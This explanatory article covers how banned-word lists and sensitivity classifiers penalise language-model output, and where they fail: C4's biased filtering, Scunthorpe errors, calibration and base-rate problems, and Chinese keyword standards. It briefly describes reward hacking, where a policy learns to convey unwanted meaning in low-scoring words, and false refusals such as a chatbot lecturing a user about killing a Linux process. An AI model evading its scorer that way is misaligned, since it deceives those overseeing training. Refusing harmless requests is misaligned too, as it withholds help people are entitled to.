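# Sensitive-content penalties in generated text: how banned-word and sensitivity rewards work and where they fail

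## What a sensitivity penalty is and where it acts

A sensitive-content penalty is a rule that makes a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, less likely to produce text that a word list or an automatic classifier marks as sensitive, such as a slur, a sexual description or a political subject that a government forbids. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about bright red blood after a bowel movement. The chatbot answers that a common cause is haemorrhoids, which are swollen veins in the lower rectum, and describes the signs that call for a doctor. Some English lists of obscene words include "rectum", so a program that checks the answer against such a list lowers its score. An answer that mentions only "a problem down there" keeps its full score, although the patient learns less from it.

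Companies use such penalties to keep products safe, protect minors, obey the law and avoid embarrassment to their brands, and some governments demand them as a means of censorship. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) lists the usual targets as hate speech, violence, self-harm, sexually explicit material and illegal advice. It also cites reports that Ernie Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, refuses to answer politically sensitive questions. The stock-photo company Shutterstock wrote *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* to keep such words out of its search suggestions. China has a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. An earlier Chinese requirements document, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and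 Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, has separate sections on a keyword library, classification models and a bank of test questions for refusals.

All of these systems use a sensitivity score s(x, y), a number that is higher when the reply y to a prompt x is more sensitive. The score might be the number of matches against a word list, or the output of a classifier (a model trained on labelled examples), which is typically between 0 and 1. Its effect depends on the stage of the model's training or use at which it is applied.

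### From logits to words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the resulting probabilities are 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent. The program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

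Now suppose "all" is on a list of unwanted words. A hard ban sets its probability to zero, which raises the other three words to 59 percent for "the", 26 for "your" and 15 for "that". A soft penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the word's logit. With a deduction of 2, "all" falls from 44 to about 10 percent. The difference between the two methods matters most when one word fits far better than the rest. If the logit for "all" had been 6, the same deduction would have left it at 93 percent, while a hard ban would still have removed it and forced a worse word into the sentence. Because context can outweigh a soft penalty, the penalty lets through a word that a medical answer needs, but also a slur that a hateful prompt makes almost inevitable.

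Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tried both forms on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used test of how readily models produce toxic text. Their word filter set the probability of listed words to zero. Their softer method added a term to each token's logit based on how strongly the token was associated with toxic or non-toxic text in a labelled collection.

### How reward changes the model

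Unlike either of those methods, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model being trained, called the policy, writes replies to many prompts. A scoring program gives each reply a number called the reward, and an optimiser uses the rewards to adjust the policy's parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the update to two factors: the direction in which the parameters must move to make a reply more likely, and a number for how good the reply was. The reply becomes more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one common family of algorithms, the number is the reply's reward minus the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt.

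An invented example shows how a penalty can reverse this. The policy writes three replies to the question about bleeding: a plain answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness, a vague one that scores 0.6, and a refusal that scores 0.3. The plain answer beats the average of the other two by 0.45, so training makes it more common. If the designers subtract 0.5 for the listed word, the plain answer drops to 0.4, slightly below that average, and training favours the vague answer instead. Algorithms of this family also apply a single number to every token in the reply, as Lambert notes, so the sentence about when to see a doctor loses probability along with the word "rectum".

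A policy trained on rewards can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The traditional safeguard is a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. For each reply, the trainer compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to it, and subtracts a cost where the policy has moved away. This cost is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The larger the penalty's weight, β, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less the reward influences it. The KL penalty therefore conflicts with the sensitivity penalty wherever the reference model would be likely to use a listed word.

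Many current training recipes omit the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10*, a talk that accompanies the book, Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning and that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither the penalty nor a reference model. He adds that verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, are much less prone to exploitation than learned reward models. That is a reasonable defence of omitting the penalty for mathematics and code, but it does not extend to a sensitivity classifier, which is itself a learned score with errors that a policy can exploit.

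### Four points of action

Designers can apply a sensitivity score before training, during generation, in the training reward, or after the reply is complete.

Before training, the score determines which text the model learns from. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of C4, a collection of 156 billion tokens of English web text that was filtered with a blocklist of offensive words. A draft Chinese standard on training data, which CSET also translated, has an appendix of requirements for keyword libraries and classification models. Such filtering changes what the model knows. A filter that drops every page containing "rectum" removes medical pages along with pornography. Filtering gives no control over how the model responds to a particular prompt, and it can remove knowledge useful for safety. Jurafsky and Martin cite research in which models trained on filtered data were somewhat less toxic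 but also worse at detecting toxicity.

Intervening during generation is the easiest choice to reverse. An operator with access to the logits can turn a word list on for a children's game and off for a hospital without retraining the model. The drawback is that the rule acts before the rest of the sentence is written. A rule that blocks "rectum" everywhere applies regardless of the medical advice that would have followed, and the model has to continue from whatever token it gets instead.

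In its simplest form, a training penalty subtracts λ times the sensitivity score from the reward. This builds a preference against sensitive content into the model's parameters, so the preference applies wherever the model runs. The policy can also learn to organise a whole reply differently, which no rule about single tokens can teach it. The penalty shifts probabilities but guarantees nothing about any individual reply, and it acts directly only on replies the policy wrote during training. If the designers later change the list, they have to train the model again.

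Operators who want something close to a guarantee need to check the finished text. Modern chat products run separate filter models, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, on prompts and responses, as a later chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. A filter can assess the entire reply, and the operator can block any reply that scores above a chosen threshold. But the filter cannot repair an answer or change the model's tendencies. The operator can only withhold the reply, substitute a stock message or have the model try again.

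Most large products combine several of these layers. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), for instance, lists both new training methods and new guardrails. So an outside researcher who sees a chatbot refuse a question usually cannot tell which layer caused the refusal.

### Scoring the request or the reply

Designers must also choose which text to score. Many safety systems have judged the user's request to decide whether the model should answer at all. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One has the tone of an engineering exercise, and the other opens by asking the model to "tell me how". OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse by judging the user's intent, answered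 the first in full and refused the second, although both asked for the same information.

Models can also make the opposite error and refuse innocent requests. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user asks an early chatbot how to kill a Linux process, meaning how to stop a running program, and the word "kill" is enough to make the model lecture the user on the ethics of ending life. Lambert warns against blaming training alone for such refusals, since an operator's instructions to a deployed model also affect them.

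Scoring the reply would treat the two pyrotechnic answers alike, because the same details would earn the same score. But it also causes errors, as with the haemorrhoid answer. If the scorer receives the reply without the request, "Yes, I completely agree" gets the same low score after a racist remark as after a remark about the weather. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which scores short texts in isolation from speaker, target and conversation. This is why the score is written as s(x, y), with the prompt included. Yuan and colleagues judge the reply using reward models that take both the prompt and the final answer as input.

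### Failures and how researchers measure them

Missed content is sensitive text that gets a low score. Hartmann and colleagues mention implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge and which Perspective systematically failed to catch. Over-blocking means suppressing harmless text or refusing a harmless request; the latter is usually called false refusal. Evasion is a miss that happens because a user or policy has adapted to the scorer. A user may respell a slur, or a policy may learn during training to convey the same unwanted meaning in words that score low. Evasion by a policy is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure.

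The most common measure of the toxic text that gets through is expected maximum toxicity. Gehman and colleagues had each model continue a prompt 25 times, scored every continuation with Perspective, kept the highest score and averaged these maxima over all prompts. They also reported how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. Both figures describe bad cases, so they can look alarming even for a model that is usually harmless. If one continuation in forty is toxic and the continuations are independent, 47 percent of prompts will produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

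These numbers also depend on a scorer that has changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues describe how rescoring the same RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version of Perspective cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. When one paper reports lower toxicity than another, part of the difference may therefore come from when the text was scored. Nobody will be able to repeat the measurement after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which record how Perspective behaved but can't be used to score the output of new models. They also warn of circularity, because researchers have used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. A model that has learned Perspective's mistakes will then do well on the test.

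Perplexity is the standard proxy for fluency and measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens with total probability P, perplexity is P to the power −1/n. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and lower values count as more fluent. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons between models with different tokenisers are unreliable. Dull, repetitive text can also have low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

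The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), language models filled in a survey about abortion while playing 627 personas. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, refused for 52, 64 and 55 of the personas in three runs (8 to 10 percent), and no other model in the study refused any. Some of its refusals said that a minor was involved. A strict assessor might count those as correct, which would lower the rate, so any false refusal rate depends on who decided which requests were harmless.

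## Word lists and what they miss

The simplest way to score sensitivity is to have a program compare the reply with a list of words, with no model of what the sentence means. The program usually ignores the prompt as well, so s(x, y) depends only on the reply y. The result varies with how the program cleans the text, what it counts as a match and how it turns matches into a score.

### From text to matches

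Cleaning, or normalisation, removes differences that should not matter. Almost every program converts capitals to lower case, so "RECTUM" and "rectum" match the same entry. Stricter programs turn symbols back into the letters they resemble ("$" into "s", "0" into "o"), delete invisible characters, or remove spaces and punctuation. Each step catches disguised words but also creates new false matches. Without its spaces, "as soon as" contains "ass". In 2008, the filter on the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, compared words by sound and blocked searches for the town's name because "whak" sounded too close to an obscenity.

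The program then looks for matches. A substring rule matches the listed letters anywhere, even inside a longer word. A whole-word rule requires a word boundary on both sides. A stemming rule cuts off endings such as "-ing" and "-es" and compares what remains. Regular expressions let the designer write a pattern, such as "an *a* at the start of a word, then two *s*'s, with any spaces or punctuation in between".

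A toy list with two entries, "ass" and "sex", can be tried on two invented sentences. The harmless one, about students who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, is "The Essex class was as slow as ours at sexing chicks." The hostile one is "Those asses are vermin, and we should drive every one of them out of town."

| Matching rule | Harmless sentence | Hostile sentence |
|---|---|---|
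| Substring | 3 matches: "Essex", "class", "sexing" | 1 match: "asses" |
| Whole word | 0 | 0 |
| Stem | 1 match: "sexing" | 1 match: "asses" |
| Regular expression (start of a word, gaps allowed) | 2 matches: "as slow", "sexing" | 1 match: "asses" |

No rule gives the hostile sentence the higher score. Whole-word matching correctly ignores the students but misses a plain plural. Stemming catches the plural but wrongly flags the chicks. Only the regular expression would also catch "a s s e s", but because it allows gaps between letters, it falsely matches "as slow". These sentences are deliberately awkward, and all four rules would flag a listed slur in its ordinary spelling.

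A better rule would not solve the main problem, though. The dangerous part of the hostile sentence is the call to drive out "vermin", which neither entry on the list covers. Replacing "asses" with "people" reduces the score to zero under every rule but leaves the threat in place. The designer could add "vermin" to the list, but then advice on rats in the cellar would score too.

### The Scunthorpe problem

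The substring error is often called the Scunthorpe problem. In April 1996 the profanity filter of AOL, then a large internet provider, prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. People in Penistone in Yorkshire have had the same trouble with email, and in 2004 filters stopped messages from reaching the Horniman Museum in London. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium said a main reason for renaming the fictional god Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath was that automatic filters were flagging the old name as a racial slur.

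The usual remedy is a list of permitted exceptions, which is how Whakatāne's name was unblocked, but this only fixes errors that someone has already noticed. Whole-word matching prevents most Scunthorpe errors in advance, but it can't distinguish two meanings of the same word. In 2008 OneNewsNow, an American news site, automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" in an agency report, so the sprinter Tyson Gay appeared as "Tyson Homosexual".

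Whole-word matching is even harder in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so a program has to estimate where each word begins. In July 2011, after claims that the former leader Jiang Zemin had died, Chinese censors blocked searches for his surname. The same character means "river", so searches about the Yangtze failed as well.

### From matches to a score

A yes/no score is 1 if anything matched and 0 otherwise. A count adds one point for each match. A weighted sum allows for severity:

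s(y) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Here cᵢ is the number of times entry i occurs in the reply and wᵢ is the weight the designer gave it. Suppose "rectum" has a weight of 0.1 and a racial slur a weight of 1. An answer about haemorrhoids that mentions the rectum three times scores 0.3, and an insult with one slur scores 1. A plain count would reverse the order, scoring them 3 and 1. One source of weights was HateBase, an online resource that indexed its entries by region and severity and closed in 2022.

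A less obvious weakness of yes/no scores is that they penalize long texts more often. Suppose one in every 10,000 words of harmless prose matches the list by accident, and these matches are independent. A 100-word page then has a 1 percent chance of at least one match, a 1,000-word page almost 10 percent, and a 5,000-word page 39 percent. This matters a good deal when someone applies the rule to the whole web, but hardly at all for a chatbot's short replies.

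### What one list removed from C4

Shutterstock chose words for its search-suggestion list by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and admitted that the choice was subjective. The list covers 27 languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. Shutterstock no longer maintains it, according to *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, its successor. The successor merges many such lists from the web into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and still asks for native speakers to review them.

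C4's makers applied the English list to a copy of the web from April 2019 and dropped every page that contained even one entry. But a word that is unsuitable as a suggestion in a photo library may still be acceptable in a language model's training data. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published the collection with and without this filter, so readers can examine its effect.

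The blocklist reduced C4 from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. It removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text. Removed pages averaged some 1,400 tokens, and surviving pages about 430. Some of that gap is presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, and some may be because the removed pages include long erotic stories. The totals don't show how much each contributes.

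Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The remaining 69 percent were not necessarily all removed in error, since a page about politics can also be hateful. But it is unlikely that most of them were the obscene material the filter was meant to remove.

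The researchers also used 22 search patterns for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion to check which groups of people the removed pages mentioned. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers then read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. In this small sample, the list was right more often than wrong, but a considerable share of what it removed was ordinary writing about gay people.

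The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled. One reason for the disparity is that the meaning of a listed word depends on who uses it. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a reclaimed slur, which is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one.

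These percentages may be off because they come from a model trained on tweets, which may misjudge web pages and pick up informality as much as dialect. The blocklist also explains only part of why C4 contains so little African American English. Pages in that dialect make up 0.07 percent of the filtered collection, and restoring the ones the blocklist removed would raise that only to about 0.11 percent. Most of the shortage must come from the web sample itself or from C4's other filters, one of which drops any page that a language detector gives less than a 99 percent probability of being English.

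Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained on such data will work poorly on text from and about minorities. They did not train models to test this, but recommended against using blocklists to filter web data based on the removal figures alone. They add that text can be hateful or lewd without containing any "bad" word, for example through innuendo, so the filter also misses some of the text it was meant to remove.

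### GPT-2 with the list switched on

The best-known measurement of how much a list leaves in comes from 2020. For their hard ban on GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues used the same Shutterstock list. They applied it to the small version of the model, which wrote continuations of up to 20 tokens. (A word can span several tokens, which complicates such a ban.)

| | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | At least one toxic continuation in 25, toxic prompts | At least one toxic continuation in 25, non-toxic prompts |
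|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-2 with word filter | 0.68 | 0.48 | 81% | 43% |
| GPT-2 with soft penalty on toxic words | 0.70 | 0.46 | 80% | 39% |
| GPT-2 after more training on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 59% | 23% |

Banning the listed words outright barely reduced toxicity. It worked about as well as the soft penalty and much worse than further training on non-toxic web text.

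These numbers are dated, because GPT-2 was a raw text predictor without the safety training that chatbots now get, and Perspective, which did the scoring, has since changed. But the explanation for the small effect still applies. After hateful text, many of the words that could replace a banned word are hateful too, and few of them are on any list. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model they tested to produce at least one extremely toxic continuation, with a score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were already toxic. Others were harmless but ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which an insult could easily follow.

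Scorer error may explain part of the small drop in toxicity after word filtering. Toxicity classifiers give high scores to harmless text that merely mentions a minority, and some of the remaining toxicity may have been such text. But Gehman and colleagues acknowledge that these classifiers also rely too heavily on swearwords and slurs. The filter removes exactly those words, so this bias should have made it look more effective, which makes the small drop stronger evidence against it. When the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 80 percent. The exact values could therefore be wrong, but hardly by enough to make the filter a success.

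### Lists in live use

Companies still use word lists with language models. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot came with a list of 1,170 blocked words, according to *Banned*, an article from New York University's engineering school. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU researcher, called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users. GitHub stored the words as hashes, scrambled codes that can't be read back directly, but anyone can guess a word, compute its hash and check whether it is on the list.

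In February 2024, the cybersecurity committee of the Standardization Administration of China released TC260-003, the earlier requirements document for generative AI services. It calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week. The library must cover 17 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including obscenity and incitement to subvert state power, and each needs at least 200 keywords. Nine concern discrimination, and each needs at least 100. These minimums total 2,500, so providers have wide discretion over the other 7,500 required entries.

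The same document limits refusals. The provider must draw at least 300 questions at random from a bank of acceptable ones, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it ought to refuse. The 5 percent limit is firmer than the minimum of 10,000 keywords because its clause uses "shall", while the keyword clause uses "should". TC260-003 treats "should" clauses as recommendations that do not affect the overall result of an assessment.

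The later national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), keeps all of these figures and puts them in an appendix of assessment methods marked "for Reference". The main text requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to induce illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer all others. CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

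Together, the two requirements discourage providers from refusing every question that contains a keyword. The bank of acceptable questions must cover China's political system, ethnicity, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health, which are the subjects where a question is most likely to contain one. With 300 questions, the ceiling allows 15 refusals. A provider that refused on keywords alone could easily exceed that, so it needs a more precise way to decide what the model may answer.

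Keywords are also used to assess the services. Under TC260-003, the provider gives the model at least 1,000 test questions and checks the answers against its keyword library, and at least 90 percent must pass. The provider compiles the library and may run the assessment itself, so a small library would make passing easier, which is a good reason to set a minimum size. At least 90 percent must also pass separate checks by human reviewers and by a classifier, which limits how much a provider can gain from a weak library.

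### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, ChatGPT users came across a much shorter list. When they tried to get the chatbot to write the name "David Mayer", it broke off with an error message or gave no answer. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) reported the same effect for Jonathan Turley, David Faber, Jonathan Zittrain and Brian Hood, and Willison (2024), a software developer's blog post, adds Guido Scorza. An article in the AI Incident Database attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that halted the output before it reached the user. The fault affected only the consumer apps, according to Willison, and not OpenAI's interface for programmers, so the block was in the product around the model.

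Some of the names have an obvious history. Hood, an Australian mayor, took legal action after ChatGPT produced a false story about his arrest for bribery. Turley, a law professor, said the chatbot had referred to sexual harassment accusations that apparently do not exist. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, said he had never asked to be excluded. OpenAI told The New York Times that a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection. The company fixed the error within days, but the other names in the newspaper's report still stopped the chatbot when the article appeared.

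As protection against libel, the filter was too narrow, because it would not stop a false story that described "the mayor" without naming him. It was also too broad, because it suppressed true statements about a person along with false ones and applied to everyone who shared a name. The best-known David Mayer in the affair was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the same name as an alias, and the professor's family said that this had disrupted his travel, payments and correspondence for years. The New York Times could not establish whether the alias had anything to do with ChatGPT's list.

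### Where a list is enough

The same episode shows why engineers keep using lists. They can see what caused an error in a list and fix it by deleting one line. A classifier that had learned to avoid David Mayer might need new training data, and retraining could change its scores on other texts. Unlike Perspective, a list also gives the same text the same score every year, and engineers can see exactly which word triggered a match. Looking up words takes so little computation that it works for a web-sized collection of pages or on a phone without a connection. For models that run on a user's device, the Standardization Administration of China's 2025 standard requires a local check of generated text with keyword libraries or similar technology, and regular keyword updates when the device is online.

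These advantages matter most when the unwanted thing is a particular string, such as a reserved account name or a slur that a children's game should never display. They also matter when a match only prompts a closer look. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports the moderators of independent social networks, describes how an operator can flag posts for human review or require approval before a new account with a suspicious username can interact publicly. IFTAS also urges caution with word filters in any language. In 2008 the telephone company Verizon refused to let Herman I. Libshitz register an email address with his own surname, and initially rejected his request for an exception. The block was an ordinary Scunthorpe error, and the first employee to read his complaint could have corrected it.

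## Classifiers that score text for sensitivity

Developers train a sensitivity classifier on texts that people have labeled sensitive or harmless, adjusting the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. With suitable examples, it can give a high score to a call to drive "vermin" out of town and a low score to advice about rats in the cellar, which a word list cannot do. But it also learns any biases in the examples and may be unreliable on kinds of text they leave out.

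### From labels to a score

The model computes a number z from the text and turns it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1/(1 + e^−z). During training, each example adds a loss of −log s if people labelled the text sensitive, or −log(1 − s) if they labelled it harmless. For a text labelled sensitive, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

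Training with this loss makes the score an estimate of how often people would label similar text as sensitive. If ten comments are so alike that the model has to give them all the same score s, and people labelled seven of them sensitive, the total loss is −7 log s − 3 log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.7.

A classifier's scores depend on what its labellers were asked to look for. Perspective's best-known score is for toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude or unreasonable language that would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labelling instructions let a comment count as toxic if it was either rude or seemed likely to drive people away, so the model learned a broader idea of toxicity than the published one.

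A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the texts it scores at 0.7 are sensitive. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. A model that is always 95 percent confident but right only 80 percent of the time has an error of 15 percentage points.

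Modern scorers perform about as badly. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to judge conversations, on 12 public datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points for judging users' prompts and 11.4 for judging replies. Several models assigned confidence above 90 percent to most of their predictions.

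The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides z by a constant that the developers fit on a separate set of labelled examples. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, fitted constants between 2.7 and 9.0 for six general-purpose language models that acted as moderators. A constant of 2.7 lowers a confidence of 99 percent to 85 percent, and a constant of 9 lowers it to 62 percent. The scaling cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its former size. It changed no decisions at the 0.5 threshold, because dividing z by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5, but it would substantially change a training penalty that subtracts the score itself.

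Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of toxic and harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If the scores were exactly right for that dataset, texts scoring 0.7 would include seven toxic ones for every three harmless ones. But if only 1 percent of a chatbot's replies are toxic, harmless replies are 99 times as common as toxic ones, and the ratio becomes 7 to 297. A reply scoring 0.7 then has about a 2 percent chance of being toxic.

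The last step is to choose a threshold above which a text counts as sensitive. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses. Researchers who used Perspective often chose 0.5 or 0.7, and many papers do not state the threshold.

### Certainty and severity

A text with a calibrated score of 0.7 is more likely to be sensitive than one with a score of 0.5, but its content is not necessarily worse. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for a commercial moderation service, notes that "The robot punched me" might get a higher score for violence than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes a worse attack. Similarly, an ordinary insult that every labeller recognises can score 0.97, while a veiled death threat that half of them overlook scores 0.5.

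A reward that treats the score as severity can therefore penalise text most heavily when the classifier recognises it easily, even if other text is more harmful. For example, suppose two replies are equally helpful and each earns a reward of 0.8 before the penalty. One contains a mild swearword and has a sensitivity score of 0.9. The other hints at how to frighten a former partner and scores 0.4. With a penalty weight of 1, the rewards fall to −0.1 and 0.4, so training favours the second reply.

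Subtracting a probability would be reasonable if all violations were equally harmful, because a probability multiplied by a fixed harm is the expected harm. Where harms differ, the designers need a separate probability p for each category and a harm weight h that they choose themselves:

penalty = λ(h₁p₁ + h₂p₂ + …)

With a weight of 0.1 for mild swearing and 3 for threats, the penalties in the example become 0.09 and 1.2, and training favours the reply with the swearword. Some services estimate severity directly. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety returns levels of 0, 2, 4 or 6 for each category, according to *Aetheria* (2025), a paper on a rival moderation system. *Aetheria* counted everything from level 2 upwards as harmful, which discarded the distinction between levels 2, 4 and 6.

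The choice of categories can do as much harm as errors in the scores. Google's service scores text in 16 categories, including health, religion, politics and law, because some customers want to keep advertisements or chatbots away from those topics. The answer about haemorrhoids should get a high health score. If the designers subtracted the highest of the 16 scores from the reward, they would penalize good medical answers even though the classifier had scored them correctly.

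### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when sensitive text is rare. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 are sensitive. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the sensitive replies and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 will flag 95 sensitive replies and 198 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong.

The same classifier looks very different as the share of sensitive replies changes:

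| Sensitive replies | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 200 | 95% |

Many test sets are half harmful and half harmless, like the top row. This mix is sensible for comparing classifiers, since a program that flags everything would do well on purely harmful texts. But precision on such a test, the share of flags that are correct, does not predict precision in ordinary use. In Hu's balanced test, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7 percent of harmless items and missed 24.9 percent of harmful ones. If those rates held for a chatbot with 1 percent sensitive replies, 88 percent of the flags would be wrong. The real figure would probably be lower, because some of the harmless test items were included to provoke false alarms.

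The rarity of harmful content also complicates the choice of a classifier. Hu calculated which model would have the lowest weighted error at different levels of harmful content. If a miss counts as much as a false alarm and no more than 5 percent of the content is harmful, the best of the six open general-purpose models is OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54 percent of harmful items but rarely flags harmless ones. Flagging nothing would give an even lower error by the same formula. When 5 percent of the content is harmful, its error is 0.05 per item, against 0.12 for OLMo and 0.07 for GPT-4.1-mini. But hardly anyone who installs a safety filter can think the two errors equally bad. When Hu counted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, models with fewer misses had the lowest weighted error.

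Some deployed systems avoid false alarms by flagging very little. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Gummadi, Weber and Dash (2026) had people check the decisions of the default moderation service on Bluesky, a social network. About 84 percent of the service's labels were correct, but it caught only 22 percent of the harmful posts. Someone reading its public log would see mostly correct decisions and could not tell how many harmful posts it had missed.

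### What classifiers learn from their examples

The best-known bias comes from words for groups of people. In 2018 Dixon and colleagues reported that an early Jigsaw model scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. This probably happens because people who write abusive comments often name the group they are attacking. If "gay" appears mostly in insults in the training data, a model can lower its loss by treating the word as evidence of an insult. Jigsaw published the failure and later ran a public competition to reduce it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers.

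Dialect causes a similar error. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that surface features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than features of white-aligned English. Jigsaw's Perspective also flags the dialect disproportionately, but outsiders can't explain why because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the data. The labellers may have misread the dialect, their instructions may have been poor, or the sample of texts may have been unrepresentative.

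Swearwords mislead classifiers too. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, comes with a warning that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it provides little independent check on Perspective.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one collection of hateful tweets, a single author wrote 70 percent of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90 percent of the racist ones. A model trained on that collection could learn to recognise one person's favourite phrases and still look accurate on a test set from the same source.

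Classifiers usually get worse on text unlike their training data. Perspective was trained mainly on online comments, but researchers have applied it to political speech, social media and chatbot output. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 score for detecting incivility was 0.33. (F1 combines precision with recall, the share of sensitive texts caught; 1 is perfect.) Perspective also had an undocumented limit of scoring only the first 501 characters of a text. That is enough for most online comments, but in a long chatbot answer it covers only the opening, so a slur in the third paragraph would not affect the score.

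These mistakes matter beyond moderation, since a language model trained or filtered with a classifier can inherit its errors.

### Audits of commercial services

In the largest recent audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They used four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Two of them show the range of results. Civil Comments contains long comments with mostly explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus contains human-written texts with mostly implicit hate, such as stereotypes.

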